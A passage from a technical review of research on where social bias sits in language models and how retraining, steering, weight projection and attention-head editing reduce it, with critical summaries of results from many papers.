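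Leaving the earlier layers alone may even help. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, added penalties for unequal error rates to the training of a face classifier. When they trained the whole network this way, it overfitted and was much fairer on the training images than on new ones. Training only the last layer narrowed that difference and improved all their measures of fairness. A large network can satisfy a fairness penalty by memorising its training examples, and a single linear layer has less capacity to do so. The experiments used a small image network, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

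Balancing data by gender, race or another attribute requires labels for that attribute, which many datasets lack. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) suggested that these labels might be unnecessary. It reported substantial gains from retraining the last layer on part of the original training data, held out from the first stage of training. If retraining itself produced these gains, the last layer would be an unusually good place to intervene, regardless of the data used.

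Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the gains from retraining the last layer came mainly from better-balanced data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave a clear benefit only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

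On CivilComments, a BERT with a retrained last layer had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as a BERT trained from the start on data with the same ratio. This also helps explain Orgad and colleagues' results, since a last layer seems to take its bias largely from its most recent training data. Their classifier became fairer when trained on subsampled data and unfair again when trained on the original data.

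MultiNLI is an exception. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size, although Kirichenko and colleagues had gained almost nine points with equal groups. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that reweighting can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the model remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

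### Debiasing before fine-tuning

An organisation that publishes a pre-trained model can't control how others train classifiers on it, so it would be more useful to debias the encoder once and have the effect survive fine-tuning.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether debiasing lasts through further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for bias, then replaced the classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without the penalty. For hate speech detection, they measured bias on 77,000 template sentences that mention social groups. The score adds up how far each group term's false positive rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better.

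| Second dataset | No first stage | First stage without penalty | First stage with penalty | Penalty during the final fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The debiased first stage reduced bias on both Gab and Stormfront, but most of the reduction also appeared when the first stage had no penalty. Extra training on a related dataset accounts for about 77% of the improvement on Gab and 70% on Stormfront. The penalty contributed less than two points, which on Gab is smaller than the variation between runs. Debiasing during the final fine-tuning worked much better.

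Results for other kinds of bias were mixed. In toxic tweet detection, a debiased first stage raised the share of African American English tweets that the model correctly accepted as harmless from 78.8% to as much as 81.2%. Debiasing during the final fine-tuning lowered that share. In coreference resolution, the gap between the model's scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no first stage, 10.5 with a first stage without debiasing, and 9.3 with a debiased one. The debiasing penalty therefore narrowed the gap, but by less than transfer from the first stage had widened it.

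Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the debiased encoder and training only the classifier in the second stage. This lowered the bias score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8, but raised it on Stormfront from 6.9 to 8.2. The share of harmless dialect tweets that the model accepted fell from 81.2% to 64.8%, and performance on the main tasks fell by 4.5 to 9 points. They suggest that freezing limits what the model can learn and makes it rely more on simple but misleading cues. Freezing the encoder prevents later training from undoing its debiasing, but the new classifier may still be more biased.

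Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found even less carry-over. They applied Sent-Debias to RoBERTa's word embeddings and then fine-tuned the model on biographies without pronouns. The edit reduced intrinsic bias, but the final classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even when they applied the edit at 50 times the normal strength, the pattern of bias across professions correlated at 0.96 with that of the unedited model. When they replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, the correlation was still 0.93, so the fine-tuning data alone were enough to produce much the same pattern.

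A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10% rise in the share of women in a profession was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A reduction in intrinsic bias as large as the one Sent-Debias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Steed and colleagues found that balancing the fine-tuning data changed little, although the evidence above might suggest it would solve the problem. It had seemed to do so for Orgad and colleagues before they retrained the classifier. In Steed and colleagues' test, the pattern of gaps after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern. This alone doesn't rule out smaller gaps, since halving every gap would leave the correlation at 1, but they also describe the gaps as relatively stable.

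The pronouns may explain the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues left "he" and "she" in the biographies but subsampled them to include equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the pronouns could not help predict the profession. Steed and colleagues removed the pronouns, so their model had to rely on subtler clues, which balancing may not neutralise. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also measured bias differently.

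Newer work on large language models is more optimistic about debiasing the pre-trained model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained debiasing weights on base versions of Llama and Mistral and found that they still had a strong effect when loaded into the instruction-tuned versions. The paper concludes that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will also be essentially unbiased. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the debiasing weights were added after instruction tuning and didn't have to survive it.

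Many users now adapt a model by prompting it, without further training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that the pre-trained model's biases carry over when it is prompted, and that no prompt-based remedy they tried reduced them consistently. This is compatible with Steed and colleagues' results, since prompting does not change the weights and uses no fine-tuning data that could override what the model learned before. Debiasing the model itself therefore seems more worthwhile when it will be prompted than when it will be fine-tuned.

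### What intrinsic scores can predict

Anyone who debiases an encoder before its final use has to judge the result by an intrinsic score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between intrinsic and downstream bias in word embeddings, and they advise against using intrinsic scores to measure bias in models.

Steed and colleagues found a correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias in RoBERTa, of 0.43 across professions and 0.59 across the group terms in a toxicity task. But in their regressions, the fine-tuning data explain most of this correlation. Those data contain many of the same stereotypes as the pre-training data. An intrinsic score can therefore help identify which professions are likely to have a downstream gap, even though lowering the score does little to close the gap.

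Orgad and colleagues compared two intrinsic measures, gender compression and CEAT, an association test similar to SEAT that uses words in natural sentences. In coreference resolution, compression explained 82% of the variation in downstream bias between models, and CEAT explained 25%. For the biographies, compression explained 5% of the variation in the summed gaps in true positive rates, but 45% after they had retrained the classifiers on the original data. The relationship was weaker in a second model, DeBERTa, where compression explained 20% after retraining. Compression is therefore more useful for warning that a new classifier trained on the encoder may be biased than for measuring how biased the current one is.

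Even this measure seems to work only on text from the task itself. Orgad and colleagues' correlation disappeared in *Choose Your Lenses*, where the intrinsic measure was computed on WinoBias and explained only 2.5% of the variation. A perfect intrinsic score doesn't guarantee fair predictions either. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, embeddings with an intrinsic score of zero still led to a difference of about 0.1 in F1 (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

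## Tracing and steering bias through the layers of large language models

Most people use a large language model without training a classifier on top, so they have no last layer to refit on balanced data. To reduce the model's bias by editing vectors, they must choose among dozens of layers. The choice depends on which layers bias can be read from, which layers it affects the prediction through, and which layers can be edited while leaving the model working properly, and these may be different layers.

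### Where bias can be read

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if no layers followed, to get a probability for every possible next token. Prakash and Lee (2023) used it in *Layered Bias* to compute StereoSet's stereotype score at each layer of OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. The score generally rose from the first layer and peaked in the later ones. Fine-tuning on text with swapped demographic terms lowered the models' final scores by about 3 points on average but left the pattern across layers much the same.

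The logit lens may miss bias in early layers because it reads them in the format of the last layer. Classifiers trained separately on each layer avoid this problem, but they can learn differences between prompts that have nothing to do with bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to tell bias-inducing prompts from control prompts in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The first classifiers were over 99% accurate, but only because they could detect a debiasing instruction in the control prompts.

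Huang and colleagues then added instructions of the same form to both kinds of prompt. One called demographic information a useful cue to people's behaviour, and the other called it unreliable. The classifiers for social bias were now 93.9% accurate. Both models have 80 layers, but the best layer was layer 2 in Llama and layer 79 in Qwen. Even these classifiers may detect what the instruction says about stereotypes rather than whether the model is using one.

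### Changing one component at a time

To find out where bias affects the prediction, researchers change one component and see whether the prediction changes. Vig and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in 2020, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same measures to study what debiasing does inside GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. For a prompt such as "The engineer said that", they compute

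y = p(she) / p(he)

They then replace "engineer" with "woman". The total effect is the resulting proportional change in y. The indirect effect of a neuron (one number in a layer's vectors) is the change in y when they keep "engineer" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it would have with "woman".

The neurons with the largest indirect effects were concentrated in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer. Neurons in these layers also changed most when Jeoung and Diesner debiased or fine-tuned the model. The researchers suggest that gender bias may originate in these layers and recommend that future work focus on them.

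The method may account for some of this pattern, because it swaps one word for another and the early layers hold most of the information about which word it is. A neuron there can have a large effect because it helps to identify the word "woman", even if it has nothing to do with stereotypes about engineers.

A small total effect also doesn't show that a model is fair. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to detect toxic comments lowered the total effect from 2.865 to 0.122, which Jeoung and Diesner interpret as reduced sensitivity to gender bias. But a total effect of 0.122 means that replacing "engineer" with "woman" raised the ratio of "she" to "he" by only 12% on average. A fair model should still give "she" a much higher probability than "he" after "the woman", so the fine-tuned model had probably become worse at choosing pronouns.

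Causal tracing works in the opposite direction, by damaging the input and then repairing one component. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, applied it to LLaMA 7B with prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and store every component's output.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "lifeguard", so that the model can no longer tell which profession it is.
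3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored output of one feed-forward network at one token.

If restoring a component brings back the preference for "he", that component carries information that produces the preference. To separate stereotypes from definitions, Limisiewicz and colleagues fit the equation

p(he) − p(she) = a_s × x_s + a_f × x_f + b

where x_s is people's rating of how stereotypically male a profession is and x_f is their rating of how far it is male by definition. Both run from −1 to 1. "Lifeguard" has an x_s of 0.6 and an x_f of 0. In LLaMA 7B, a_s is 0.235, a_f is 0.320 and b is 0.072, so the equation predicts that "he" will be 21 percentage points more likely than "she" after "lifeguard".

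Feed-forward networks mattered most in layers 0 to 5 at the profession word and in layers 18 to 25 (of 32) at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. The role of the early layers may explain why Jeoung and Diesner found such large effects there, since a model has to identify the profession before it can use a stereotype about it. Restoring attention outputs had more diffuse effects, which Limisiewicz and colleagues take as a sign that attention mostly passes on bias from the feed-forward networks.

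### Projecting the weights of the traced layers

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose to edit the later of the two places because it seemed to carry less information about factual gender. Their method, DAMA, changes the matrix that produces a feed-forward network's output. They first search for the outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". They then use a regression method to find the directions that best link the stereotyped prompts to these outputs. In LLaMA 7B, they remove 256 of these directions by multiplying the matrix by a projection, then move on to the next layer.

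The table gives results before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient a_s | Factual coefficient a_f | WinoBias gap (points) | StereoSet score (ideal 50) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 71.9 → 69.3 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
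| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5 → 67.1 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

In the 7B model, the edit removed almost all of the stereotype effect from pronoun prediction, but most of the bias on WinoBias and StereoSet remained. The edit also removed most of the factual effect. For a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype rating, the predicted lead of "he" over "she" fell from 39 points to 3.

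The loss of general ability was small except in the largest model. The 7B model's score on an easy set of school science questions fell by less than a point, while the 65B model's fell by 6.2 points, from 73.9% to 67.7%.

Tracing correctly indicated that the last two layers should be left out of the edit. It had suggested that the final feed-forward networks weakly counteract the bias, and when Limisiewicz and colleagues extended the edit to those layers, both bias and perplexity got worse. But they chose the exact range, layers 21 to 29 in the 7B model, partly by trial and error. They always started the edit at about the same layer and varied how far it extended, so they did not test whether editing the early layers would have worked better or worse.

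In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to keep more of the factual gender information. They replaced DAMA's regression with LEACE and called the result 2DAMA. It compares how strongly each direction varies with stereotypical and with factual gender, and leaves the directions that are almost entirely factual unchanged. The next table shows how much of each coefficient each version removed, with the stereotype coefficient first.

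| Model | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% / 34% | 50% / 45% | 45% / 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% / 50% | 60% / 51% | 51% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% / 73% | 68% / 53% | 47% / 37% |

2DAMA preserved more factual gender information than DAMA with LEACE in all three models, but it removed less of the stereotype effect. It clearly lost less factual information per unit of stereotype removed only in the 13B model. In Llama 3, DAMA with LEACE had a slightly better ratio. Factual and stereotypical gender information therefore seem hard to separate in these layers.

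Performance again declined modestly. Perplexity rose from 21.3 to 23.7 in Llama 2 7B and barely changed in the 13B model, while Llama 3's scores on two sets of science questions fell by 2.0 and 3.6 points.

In the 13B model, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in each of the twelve feed-forward networks it edited, yet the stereotype coefficient fell by only half. This is probably because DAMA and 2DAMA change only what these networks add to the residual stream. Stereotype information already in the stream from earlier layers passes the edited networks unchanged, as it would if the edit were inside attention.

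Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested 2DAMA on a translation model, where removing gender carries a further risk because many languages mark it grammatically. In translations into Czech, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical professions fell from 26.3 to 18.0 points, but the gap in accuracy between male and female professions rose from 2.1 to 14.6 points. Preserving more of the factual directions limited that rise to 7.2, but left a stereotype gap of 22.4.

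### A race signal in mortgage decisions

Steering adds a signal to the residual stream at one layer after another to test where it can act. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this with Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model that they asked to approve or deny mortgages. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one application had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans.

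The model's decisions showed no racial bias. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It decided differently on the two applications in only 22 pairs, approving just the White applicant in 12 and just the Black applicant in 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the residual streams at the last token. At each layer l, they averaged the difference over all pairs:

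d_l = mean of (vector for Black name − vector for White name)

The length of d_l grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal through most of its layers and suppresses it at the end.

Both parts of this conclusion need caution. The difference was about 1% of the size of the individual vectors at both layers 24 and 46, so it seems to have grown only about as fast as the vectors between those layers. The drop at the end may be an artefact, because the software library they used normally returns the last layer's vectors after the model's final normalisation, which rescales them, and the other layers' vectors before it.

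The steering experiment used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the White applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann added α × d_l to these 32 applications at every second layer, with α up to 40. The strongest setting turned almost all the approvals into denials at layers 18 to 24 but had little effect in early and late layers, even though d_l is longest in the late layers.

Tripathy and Buckmann also ran the three other combinations of name, original decision and direction, and none flipped nearly as many decisions. Steering approved Black applicants towards the White average with the same strength did not produce mass denials, which suggests that the effect was not just damage from a large edit. The reverse test, which tried to turn Black applicants' denials into approvals, also had much less effect. They infer a latent bias that works in only one direction, but many of the denied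 applicants may simply have had such poor credit that a small push could not change the decision.

To test whether the late-layer difference contains anything relevant to the decision, they took d_l from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24 instead. The late vectors worked even better than layer 24's own vector. A strength of 10 was enough to flip all 32 approvals with the layer 46 vector. They conclude that the late layers still carry a strong racial signal but that the model has learned not to use it there.

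But they did not scale the vectors to the same length. The late vectors are much longer, so the same α makes a much larger change. A late vector that only partly matched layer 24's direction could still have a large effect. Their placebo vectors, which came from pairs of names of the same race, flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter. A random vector as long as the one from layer 46 would have been a better control.

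Another possible, simpler explanation for why late steering fails is that later layers have to process the racial signal before it can affect the decision. Adding the signal at layer 24 would leave enough layers to do this, while adding it near the end would not. This explanation does not require the model to have a special mechanism for ignoring race.

The layers sensitive to steering differ between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best in later layers, and it changed decisions about Black applicants more than those about White applicants. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 50%, so the model was no longer answering the question properly.

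This study identifies candidate layers for debiasing but doesn't test a remedy. Tripathy and Buckmann added a racial signal to a model whose decisions were already balanced, rather than removing one from a biased model. Their application form was also very short, and Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests suggest that bias might appear with a more detailed one.

### Adjusting the final scores instead

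In *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, Xia (2025) argues that editing middle layers is too unstable and that it is better to adjust the logits, the scores the model turns into next-token probabilities. Xia tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions that each had a context evoking a stereotype and a choice of stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated answers.

The simpler of Xia's two methods, Static, runs the model with and without the context and computes

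corrected logits = logits with context − γ × (logits with context − logits without context)

The second method, Dynamic, multiplies each token's difference by how closely the token relates to the context, so it mainly corrects tokens connected with the stereotype. The table shows results on StereoSet questions as shares of all answers, including unrelated answers, which the usual stereotype scores leave out.

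| Method | Llama: stereotypical | Llama: unrelated | Qwen: stereotypical | Qwen: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context included | 61.5% | 1.7% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| Context removed | 18.5% | 4.2% | 16.8% | 3.7% |
| Static, γ = 1 | 31.7% | 9.6% | 33.4% | 9.8% |
| Static, γ = 1.5 | 20.1% | 15.1% | 21.9% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 10.7% |

Dynamic reduced stereotypical answers by 62% in Llama and 69% in Qwen, and only 0.6% of the answers were invalid. When Xia steered the models at layer 16, 97% of the answers were invalid at every strength tried.

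Xia's methods compute a new correction for each question, whereas a projection at the output removes the same direction from every input. They can therefore adjust to a bias that depends on a combination such as gender and occupation. The correction also can't disrupt later layers.

Dynamic's results are less impressive than they first appear, because simply deleting the context led to fewer stereotypical answers and fewer unrelated ones. Dynamic can work only if the user knows which part of the prompt to delete. It would be worth using if it kept useful information from the context, but Xia did not test this. On two other benchmarks, Winogender and BBQ, Dynamic reduced stereotypical answers by only about a quarter.

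One result is also hard to reconcile with the method. When γ is 1, Static's formula reduces to the logits without the context, so Llama should give nearly the same answers with Static as it does without the context. But it gave stereotypical answers 31.7% of the time with Static and only 18.5% without the context. Xia doesn't explain the difference.

The case against editing middle layers rests on one steering method tested at one layer. Xia found that the context's influence peaks at layers 15 to 20 in Llama and 12 to 15 in Qwen, and concluded that edits there will be unstable. This does not follow, because a layer where the context has a strong influence could also be a good place to remove that influence. All four steering strengths were at least 1, and steering failed 97% of the time at each, which suggests that even the weakest was too strong or that the implementation was faulty.

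Still, Tripathy and Buckmann also lost valid answers when they steered Llama-3.1-8B, and so did Karvonen and Marks with Gemma-3, until they replaced the hard projection with a shift to a midpoint. So Xia's warning is reasonable for large, crude edits, but not for all edits to middle layers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, also favour intervening at the end of the model. They find the numbers in the final vector that contribute most to skewed predictions about demographic groups, and fix them at a constant value. They report less bias in three large language models with little loss of performance. They argue that changing a neuron in an early layer has little effect because later layers transform or suppress the change. This is plausible for single neurons, but less so for edits that shift a whole layer's vector along one direction.

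### Comparing layers in steering

*FairSteer* (2025) tests every layer and steers at the one that gives the highest accuracy. In every model tested, the best layer was between 13 and 15. Classifiers that detect bias were also most accurate in middle layers, so in these models steering worked best at roughly the layers where bias was easiest to detect. The method steers only when a classifier detects bias in the last token's vector, which leaves other answers unchanged and should limit the damage from a badly chosen layer.

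Huang and colleagues found that social bias was easiest to read at layer 2 in Llama and layer 79 in Qwen, but steering against it worked best at layer 15 in Llama and layer 10 in Qwen. Their final comparison tried only layers 5, 10 and 15 in Llama and layers 0, 5 and 10 of Qwen's 80, so the results can't show whether the middle or late layers would have been better.

Steering reduced the social bias score by an average of 29.7% across the two models. But steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias. Dev and colleagues had already encountered this problem with random projections in ELMo.

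The loss of ability depended on how strong the edit had to be. For social bias in Qwen, an edit of strength 0.4 at layer 10 lowered the average score on 25 ability tests by about 0.3 points. For errors of judgement such as anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), the best setting was a strength of 3 at layer 0, which lowered the average by 19 points. In Llama, the average loss was below one point.

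It also matters how much of an edit survives to the end. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CBMAS* by adding a direction at one layer of GPT-2 small and reading the result at later layers. When they added a direction for reassuring answers at layer 0, it strongly affected the preferred answer read at layer 1, but most of the effect had gone by layer 11. This fits the worry that later layers can dilute an early edit.

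However, the evidence from this experiment is weak because reassurance is not a social bias. The reassuring answer was also always option A, so the direction may have encoded the letter A more than reassurance.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, combined ablation with steering. They used TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, so the results may not carry over to language models. They measured how much its predictions changed when they altered a person's recorded race, then switched off each layer's contribution in turn.

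Layers 9 and 10 mattered most, but switching them off reduced the effect of race by only 1.3% and 1.6%. The first and last layers made almost no difference. The reductions for all twelve layers add up to no more than about 6%. Yet steering at layer 10 alone could lower the effect of race substantially. In a model for diagnosing urinary tract infections in young children, it reduced the average change in predicted probability by 0.154, but accuracy also fell by 5.5 percentage points.

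These results are compatible because switching off a layer removes only what that layer adds, while steering shifts the whole residual stream, including information about race from earlier layers. A layer can therefore be a good place to edit even if it contributes little bias of its own, and researchers who rely only on ablation could overlook it.

Even at a good layer, steering also needs the right direction and strength. Anderson and colleagues estimated another direction from criminal records by changing only the recorded race. On predictions of reoffending, steering along this direction at layer 10 slightly reduced the effect of race at strengths up to about 40, but increased it by 0.165 at a strength of 75.

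## Editing and switching off attention heads

Steering usually shifts a whole layer's vector, but an attention head is a much smaller target. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and if a few of them produced most of its bias, editing only those could leave the rest of the model unchanged. Dawkins and colleagues edited every head in one layer of BERT. Other researchers score each head, pick the highest-scoring ones, and switch them off, steer them or project directions out of them.

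### Scoring heads by gradient

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, attach a multiplier m to each head's output. It is normally 1, and setting it to 0 switches the head off. The head's score is

b = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

which is how fast the absolute SEAT effect size grows as m increases. If b is positive, turning the head down slightly should reduce the measured bias. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all heads.

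In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 attention heads had positive scores for gender bias, and they appeared in all layers. In one of these heads, the attention from "emotional" to "women" was 0.0167, but it fell to 0.0073 when "men" replaced "women" in the same sentence. Over 500 sentences, attention in the positive-scoring heads was stronger on average when the sentence matched the stereotype. The other heads did not show this pattern.

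Yang and colleagues then switched heads off. Pseudo-perplexity measures how poorly BERT predicts hidden words.

| Heads switched off | SEAT effect size | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

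Switching off the top three heads removed about a tenth of the measured bias with almost no damage to the model, and results on a set of standard language tasks barely changed. Switching off the other 42 positive-scoring heads did a lot of damage and reduced bias no further. This is unsurprising, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change to one head and may poorly predict the effect of removing many heads completely.

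Using SEAT both to choose the heads and to judge the result is circular, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a measure based on the probabilities BERT gives to "she" and "he". The benefit only partly carried over to this measure. Switching off the top 20 heads lowered the association of men with mathematics from 1.23 to 0.71 and with science from 0.97 to 0.70. The career association hardly changed, from 1.39 to 1.38, and it rose to 1.57 with all 45 heads off.

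### Projecting instead of switching off

Switching off a head that contributes to bias may also remove useful work that the head does. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) tests a gentler edit. The method swaps the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and records how each selected head's output changes. It then projects the four main directions of these changes out of that head's output.

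The next table compares this with switching heads off, for 20 heads in each of four small models. Jahan used slightly different scores to choose the two sets of heads, but the sets overlap heavily. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities a model gives to the two pronouns.

| Model | Gap: unedited | Gap: heads off | Gap: projection | Perplexity: unedited | Perplexity: heads off | Perplexity: projection |
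|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |

Projection did far less damage than switching heads off in all four models, and it reduced the gap by a similar amount in three of them. This is good evidence for preferring projection, but weaker evidence that the edit removes stereotypes, because the gap would also shrink if a model gave both pronouns a low probability. Jahan's score is based on how strongly a head's attention weights affect the prediction of the pronoun, averaged over the "he" and "she" versions. Since the score is an average and not a comparison of the two versions, a head that helps to predict pronouns in general can rank high without encoding any stereotype.

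Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap, and did not compare the result with that for randomly chosen heads. On StereoSet, which Jahan did not use to select heads, projection moved the stereotype score slightly further from the ideal of 50 in BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Jahan treats StereoSet as secondary evidence because its scores moved inconsistently.

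### Steering the outputs of selected heads

Adila and colleagues target a model's preference for answers in a certain position, without using labelled data. They attach the first option to every question as its answer, whether or not it is correct, and record each head's output at the last token. The main direction of these outputs represents "always choose the first option". They repeat this for every position and combine the directions into one per head. They then steer the heads whose outputs lie most strongly along these directions.

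They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on yes-or-no questions with the options in both orders. Steering selected heads at a tuned strength cut the standard deviation of accuracy between the two orders from 0.126 to 0.054 and raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 71.5%. Steering every head at a standard strength reduced the deviation further, to 0.023, but lowered accuracy to 67.0%.

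A small deviation alone is weak evidence that the method worked. In another model, InstructBLIP, the deviation fell from 0.242 to 0.006, but accuracy was 50.3%, about what guessing would achieve. It is also doubtful that the method would work for social bias, because nobody can list all the forms of a stereotype the way an experimenter can list all the positions an answer may take. Adila and colleagues leave such biases to future work.

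### Comparing fair and unfair answers

The methods of Yang and colleagues and of Jahan depend on word lists or paired sentences. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) present DiffHeads, a method that starts from a model's own answers. They ask the model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, once telling it to answer directly and once telling it to think step by step. All eight models tested gave far fewer unfair answers when they reasoned first.

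A second language model labels each answer as fair or unfair, and a refusal to choose counts as fair. DiffHeads then scores every head on each group of answers:

S = average over response tokens of (max(0, o · r))²

Here, o is what the head adds to the residual stream and r is a reference direction taken from the response itself. The method standardises the scores within each layer, then switches off the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The table shows the percentage of unfair answers when the models answer directly.

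| Model and dialogue | Unedited | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

These are large reductions, but the edit also lowered Llama's scores by 4.2 points on school mathematics and 6.7 on a knowledge test. Qwen's scores fell by 1.8 and 2.3 points on the same tests. Han and colleagues nevertheless say the edit has almost no effect on general ability.

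They also conclude that a small group of heads in late layers controls the bias. In the experiment behind this claim, they switched off heads in Qwen's last layer and plotted the absolute change in unfairness. This can show that the heads affect the answers, but not that removing them makes the answers fairer, and in the text they describe the change as an increase in unfairness.

### Injecting a bias to find its heads

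Ordinary prompts may not trigger a stereotype reliably enough to trace it. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) therefore teaches the model about a made-up nationality. It adds one new token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs that express a stereotype about the nationality, such as that its people are always late. It then asks the model the same questions about the invented country and a real one, and measures how much each head raises the score of the stereotyped answer relative to the neutral one. Finally, it switches off the heads that raise this score most.

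A judge model rated how stereotyped the edited models' texts about real countries were, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most of the published results combine switching off heads with a prompt that warns against stereotypes. Averaged over five models, the rating fell from 1.18 to 0.75 with the prompt alone, and to 0.51 when Islam and colleagues also switched off heads.

A smaller experiment tested, without the prompt, only the heads that injection found and the ordinary method missed. Switching these off lowered the average rating to 0.87. Switching off an equal number of random heads lowered it to 1.03, almost half of that reduction. Switching off heads that only the ordinary method found lowered it to 0.91, so injection improved the choice of heads slightly.

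Islam and colleagues also used the injection data to steer a single layer, again with the warning prompt. The average rating was 0.51, the same as with heads switched off, so targeting heads instead of a whole layer had no clear advantage for these stereotypes. Steering did not lower MMLU scores, while switching heads off lowered them by up to five points.

### Queries, keys and values

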